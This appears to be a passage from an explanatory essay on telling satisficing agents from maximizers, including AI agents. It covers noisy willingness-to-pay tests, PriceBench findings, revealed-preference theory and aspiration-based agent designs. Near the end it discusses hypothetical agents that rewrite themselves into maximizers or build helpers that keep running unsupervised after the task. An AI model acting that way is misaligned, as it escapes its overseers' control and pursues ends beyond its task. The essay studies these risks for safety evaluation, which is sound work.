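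A tester needs to offer several prices to estimate both an agent's willingness to pay and its noise scale, because different combinations of the two can give the same acceptance rate at a single price. At a price of 1, an agent with a willingness to pay of 0.75 and a noise scale of 0.5 accepts 38 percent of offers, and so does the agent with a willingness to pay of 0 and a noise scale of 2. At a price of 3, the first accepts only 1 percent of offers and the second accepts 18 percent.

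Kireyev's PriceBench uses a model of this type to separate a language model's willingness to pay from the noise in its choices. Noise weakens the reactions to price and quality by the same factor, so their ratio gives a willingness to pay that doesn't depend on the noise. More capable language models tended to choose more consistently, but consistency had almost no correlation with willingness to pay. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point of review score on a $250 room, the Mini version $222 and the Nano version $500.

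Five of the 28 models responded to the order of the offers rather than their content, choosing whichever hotel came first in the list 88 to 100 percent of the time. If a tester always listed "keep level 95" before "pay for level 99", such a model would look almost perfectly satisfied. Reversing the order exposes the problem, because the model would then choose nearly every improvement.

Raising the stakes can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. At ten times the stakes, the curved maximizer's willingness to pay for the step from 99 to 100 rises from 0.3 to 3 units. If the noise stays the same, the maximizer accepts 73 percent of offers at a price of 1, and about 15 trials are enough to detect the difference. The tester should check that the noise has not grown with the stakes.

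No number of noisy trials can show that an agent's willingness to pay is exactly zero. Suppose an agent accepts 378 of 1,000 offers at a price of 1, and the noise scale is known to be 2. The best estimate of its willingness to pay is close to zero, but the 95 percent interval extends to about 0.26 units. If its costs are linear, an agent willing to pay 0.26 units would accept a cost of 260 units when the stakes were a thousand times higher. A tester should therefore report that willingness to pay was below 0.26 units at the stakes tested.

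## What a verdict can claim when a satisficer can be redescribed as a maximizer

Suppose the tester has ruled out false beliefs, trained habits and noise, and the agent still behaves exactly like the threshold satisficer. A critic can argue that a satisficer is only a maximizer with capped utility, or one that counts the cost of searching. If so, the tests have only distinguished one kind of maximizer from another.

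The critic has a good case about the threshold satisficer. A maximizer could assign a value of 1 to any level of at least 95 and 0 to any lower level. It could then subtract 0.001 for each unit of cost up to 5, and a million for any larger cost. When indifferent, it would keep what it has. If the tester offers one improvement at a time, this maximizer accepts a cost of up to 5 to go from 90 to 95, but no cost to reach 92 or to go beyond 95. Its limit stays at 5 even when the stakes rise a thousandfold. None of the pricing tests can distinguish it from the threshold satisficer.

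Someone would think to write down this utility function only after watching the satisficer. The two agents also choose differently when the tester shows several offers at once. If the offers are 96 for 4 units and 95 for 2 units, the maximizer picks the one that requires fewer units, while the satisficer picks whichever it looks at first.

### Fixed and hidden search orders

How far a satisficer can be redescribed as a maximizer depends on the order in which it looks at its options. Suppose a satisficer has a standard of 95 and always looks at 92 first, then 96, then 99. All three results are free, and if no available result meets the standard, it takes the best one.

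| Results on offer | The satisficer takes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 92 and 96 | 96 | Only 96 meets the standard |
| 92 and 99 | 99 | Only 99 meets the standard |
| 96 and 99 | 96 | It sees 96 first |
| 92, 96 and 99 | 96 | It sees 96 before 99 |

A maximizer that ranks 96 first, 99 second and 92 last makes the same four choices. The construction works for any number of options. The maximizer ranks every acceptable option above every unacceptable one, orders the acceptable ones by how early the satisficer looks at them, and orders the unacceptable ones by value. If a menu contains acceptable options, the satisficer takes the first one it looks at, which is also the one the maximizer ranks highest. If it contains none, both agents take the option with the highest value.

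The ranking puts 96 above 99, so this maximizer is not maximizing success. If the tester reverses the list, the satisficer takes 99 instead of 96, and the critic needs a new utility function. Capping the utility function avoids this problem. Rubinstein and Salant's *A model of choice from lists* studies agents that take the first, or the last, of the best options in a list. A satisficer that reads from the top fits this description if 96 and 99 count as equally good and 92 as worse.

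Often the tester cannot see the search order. Suppose an agent takes 92 over 96, 96 over 99, and 99 over 92. No utility function fits these choices, because 92 would have to be worth more than itself. But a satisficer with a standard of 90 could have made all three by taking whichever result it saw first. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, state the general result that if nobody observes the search, an agent that examines options one by one could have made any final choices. Caplin and colleagues add that satisficing has testable implications for final choices only if the search order never changes. Those implications are then the same as the implications of maximizing some utility function, as the table shows.

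Aguiar and colleagues found a similar equivalence for choices that vary randomly. If the probability of each search order doesn't depend on the menu, a satisficer's choices match those of a maximizer whose tastes change from trial to trial. For example, when every option is acceptable, the satisficer takes the first option in a random search order, just as the maximizer takes the top option in a random ranking.

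A maximizer can also be redescribed as a satisficer. Aguiar and colleagues point out that it is a limiting case in which no option is good enough, so the agent examines every option and takes the best. The equivalence alone therefore gives no reason to think that an agent described both ways is really maximizing.

### Standards that depend on the menu

A utility function may not fit the choices of a satisficer whose standard depends on which options are available. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) gives an example with four options, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the agent. When all four are available, the agent accepts any option worth at least 1, so *x*, *y* and *z* are all acceptable. When only *x*, *y* and *z* are available, it accepts only *z*.

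A maximizer willing to take *x* while *z* is available must value *x* at least as much as *z*, and one that rejects *x* in favour of *z* must value *z* more. No single utility function over the options is consistent with both choices. The agent violates contraction consistency, the condition that an option acceptable in a large menu must stay acceptable when the menu shrinks.

Tyson's explanation is that a long menu makes it harder for the agent to notice its own preferences. The agent notices that *z* is better than *x* when it has three options but not when it has four. Unlike satisficing with a hidden search order, which can fit any choices, this theory rules some out. The agent may accept *x* alongside *z*, but accepting *x* while rejecting *z* would contradict the ranking it revealed in the smaller menu.

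To look for such a pattern, a tester has to repeat each menu many times, because one trial shows only one of the acceptable options. The result would be informative if the agent sometimes took *x* from the four options but never from the three. Even a maximizer with randomly changing tastes could not do this if its tastes varied in the same way for both menus, because whenever it liked *x* best of the four, it would also have liked *x* best of the three.

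A standard that rises with the length of the menu causes a similar conflict. For example, the students who searched for valuable sums had a standard of $9.54 for ten simple sums and $15.54 for forty. A student with these standards would accept either $12 or $16 from a short list, which suggests indifference, but only the $16 if both were in a long list. The experiment did not test this directly, because it did not compare short lists with longer versions of the same lists.

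A maximizer may choose differently when an option is added to the menu, for two reasons. First, the menu itself may carry information. Tyson mentions the economist Amartya Sen's example of a person who would accept an invitation to tea but may decline it if the host offers a choice of tea or heroin, because the extra option changes what the guest knows about the host. Second, comparing four options may take more effort than comparing three, and a maximizer that counts this effort may compare less carefully.

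The threshold satisficer does not violate contraction consistency, because its standard is always 95. In *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, van Rooij (2011) sets fixed standards aside as "rather uninteresting" and studies agents for which "good" depends on the alternatives. But fixed standards are the harder case for a tester, because a capped utility function can produce the same choices.

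### Evidence from the search

Records of what an agent selects during its search can rule out more than final choices can. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, give small examples of behaviour that no satisficer could produce, whatever order it searched in. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B first selects A and then switches to B. If it is a satisficer, B must be better than A, and A must fall short of its standard, because it kept looking after finding A. Suppose the same agent then settles on A when choosing among A, B and C. Since A falls short, a satisficer would settle on it only after looking at everything and finding nothing acceptable, but in that case it would have chosen B over A.

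A tester can apply this check to an AI agent by logging which options it opens and which one it would submit at each point. The log can show that the agent is not a satisficer with fixed preferences and a fixed standard, but it cannot distinguish such a satisficer from a maximizer that stops at its reservation level.

### Whether all the costs can be counted

This brings back the second half of the critic's claim, that satisficing is maximizing with search costs included. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who summarizes this view but rejects it. On this view, satisficing is simply a theory of search that allows for the cost of computation, so Simon's wider programme of bounded rationality, which studies how agents with limited knowledge and computing power decide, would be "just a minor tweak" on the theory of optimal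 search.

The view has mathematical support. A reservation level is optimal when each look has a fixed cost, and the economist Salant derived satisficing from the cost of complexity. He modelled a decision maker as a simple machine and measured the complexity of its rule by the number of internal states it needs. The rules that best trade off utility against complexity are satisficing procedures whose standard depends on what the machine has already seen.

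Simon's defenders reply that a result about the best rule does not describe how an agent arrives at its rule. One of them, Callebaut, stresses Simon's distinction between what an agent decides and how it decides, and argues that the optimum is too hard to compute in most natural situations. To find its reservation level, an agent would have to do the calculation that satisficing is meant to spare it.

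Adding the cost of the calculation to the model does not solve the problem. In the earlier search example, the optimal level of 95 gave an average of 95 after costs, while settling for 90 gave 93.75. If calculating the optimal level costs 2 units, an agent does better to settle for 90 without calculating, since that loses only 1.25. But it has to do much of the calculation to find out how small the loss is. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that estimate also has a cost.

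The two sides are partly answering different questions. A designer with full information could choose a satisficing rule because it is optimal, and the agent could then follow the rule without calculating anything. Changing the search conditions, as in the earlier tests, can help distinguish that agent from one that does the calculation itself.

Even then, someone can defend the optimal account by adjusting the costs. They would have to assume that equally simple sums took the students more effort on a short screen than on a long one. This is possible, but a theory that allows a new cost for every result can fit any data, as can satisficing with a hidden search order. The claim that an agent is maximizing with all costs included has empirical content only if the tester measures the costs separately or holds them fixed across tests.

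### Satisficers that become maximizers

In AI safety, the distinction matters partly because of what an agent might build or turn itself into. Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* concerns an agent that is content with a certain expected amount of something, such as nine paperclips. It is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. The argument has three steps:

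1. An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will make at least as many on average as one that satisfices, because the satisficer sometimes chooses a worse action.
2. If some plan meets the satisficer's standard, then turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to that maximizer meets the standard too.
3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting itself is the easier way to succeed.

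Armstrong allowed an exception when others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. The first two steps show only that the satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximizer, not that it wants to. The third step gives the satisficer a reason to become one only if it prefers easy plans.

A commenter gave a case in which the satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally, who is content with nine expected paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she declines. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her standard. She would decline the nine if she were a maximizer, which would raise her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

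Sally would not need to if she could commit to a whole plan in advance, since "decline the nine" meets her standard. But in this game, a maximizer would follow the same plan. When several plans meet the standard, a satisficer that chooses whole plans can still pick one that is not the best.

Other commenters moved the limit inside the utility function. Armstrong's satisficer calculates the expected number of paperclips, then caps it at nine. A capped maximizer caps the number in each outcome at nine before averaging. The next table compares the two using Sally's game and a gamble adapted from the comments.

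| Choice | Satisficer content with 9 expected | Maximizer with value capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 20, or a 90% chance of a million | Either will do | Takes the 20, because 9 is more than 8.1 |
| In Sally's game, stay as it is or become a paperclip maximizer | Changes, because 8.5 is too low and 9 is enough | Indifferent, because both give 8.5 |

The cap removes the agent's incentive to change in Sally's game. In the first choice it even gives the agent a reason not to change, since a paperclip maximizer would take the gamble and risk ending up with nothing. But the capped maximizer has reason to avoid such a successor only to the extent that it endangers the first nine paperclips, so it has no reason to avoid one that secures nine and then makes millions.

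The cap therefore addresses Armstrong's argument about incentives but leaves much of his worry about safety unresolved. One commenter thought a more likely danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizing assistant to gather resources, and that the assistant might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had what it wanted. An agent that cannot rewrite its own code could still build such an assistant.

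### Agents that aim for a range

Some researchers have designed agents that do not maximize and also have an upper limit. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that receives a model of its environment and a range within which its expected total result must fall. The range can cover several measures at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. With one measure, and a range that contains only the score 95, the procedure works roughly as follows:

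1. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected scores it could still achieve afterwards.
2. It picks an action freely. Suppose this action leaves 97 to 100 within reach, so the closest it can get to 95 is 97.
3. It picks another action that errs in the opposite direction. Suppose this one leaves 85 to 93 within reach, so the closest it can get is 93.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with the odds that make the average 95. Here the odds are even.
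5. It then aims for 97 or 93, depending on the action it took, and repeats the procedure.

The agent's target is an expected score of 95, so no single run has to score 95. A tester who saw scores scattered around 95 might wrongly conclude that the agent had no target.

This agent is harder to describe as an expected-utility maximizer than the threshold satisficer is. Given a choice between a certain 98 and an even chance of 92 or 98, it must take the gamble, because only the gamble averages 95. For the same reason, it must take the gamble over a certain 92. To prefer the gamble both times, an expected-utility maximizer would have to value 92 above 98 and also 98 above 92. A maximizer that was indifferent between 92 and 98 could make the same choices, but it would not pay for the gamble. This agent would pay, if money were not among the measures it had to control.

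Many policies can keep the expected result within the range, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety by letting the agent favour actions that have less variable results or are close to a known default policy. They recommend against maximizing any of these safety criteria. They suggest choosing at random with a bias towards safer actions, because a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The guarantee holds only for finite environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation and has an accurate model of what its actions do.

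The agent performs some maximizing calculations. It works out what a maximizer would do from each situation to find the highest expected score within reach, and it does the same for a minimizer. Someone who inspected its code could find an optimizer inside and wrongly conclude that the agent maximizes its score. Looking inside an agent therefore doesn't show whether it is a maximizer unless one also knows how the calculations affect its actions.

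### What to report, and when the label matters

A tester can report the shape of the agent's tradeoffs over the range tested. For an agent like the threshold satisficer, the tester might report that it accepted costs of up to 5 units to go from 90 to 95, that this limit stayed the same at ten times the stakes, and that the most it would accept for anything above 95 was below 0.26 units. The tester can also list which agents these results exclude, such as the proportional maximizer, and which remain, including both the threshold satisficer and the maximizer with the million-unit penalty.

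Calling an agent a satisficer is a stronger claim because it concerns how the agent reaches its decisions. The claim does not help predict the agent's tradeoffs within the tested range. It can matter when the agent delegates work or builds a successor, but even then the label alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

Suppose an agent at level 90 can use 4 units to reach 95 by doing the work itself. It can also use 4 units to hand the job to a helper that will continue to 100 at other people's expense.

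| Agent | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| Proportional or curved maximizer | The helper, because it values the extra points |
| Capped maximizer | Either, or the helper if it costs slightly less |
| Threshold satisficer | Whichever it considers first |
| Agent that aims for an expected score of 95 | Its own work, or a random choice between the helper and staying at 90 |

Only the proportional and curved maximizers value what the helper does beyond 95, but none of the agents firmly rejects it. Even the agent designed by Dima and colleagues could use the helper half the time and stay at 90 the other half, since that also averages 95. A preference for less variable results would make it more likely to do the work itself. A tester worried about delegation should therefore offer the agent a choice of helpers, including one that keeps going after the job is done, and vary their prices.
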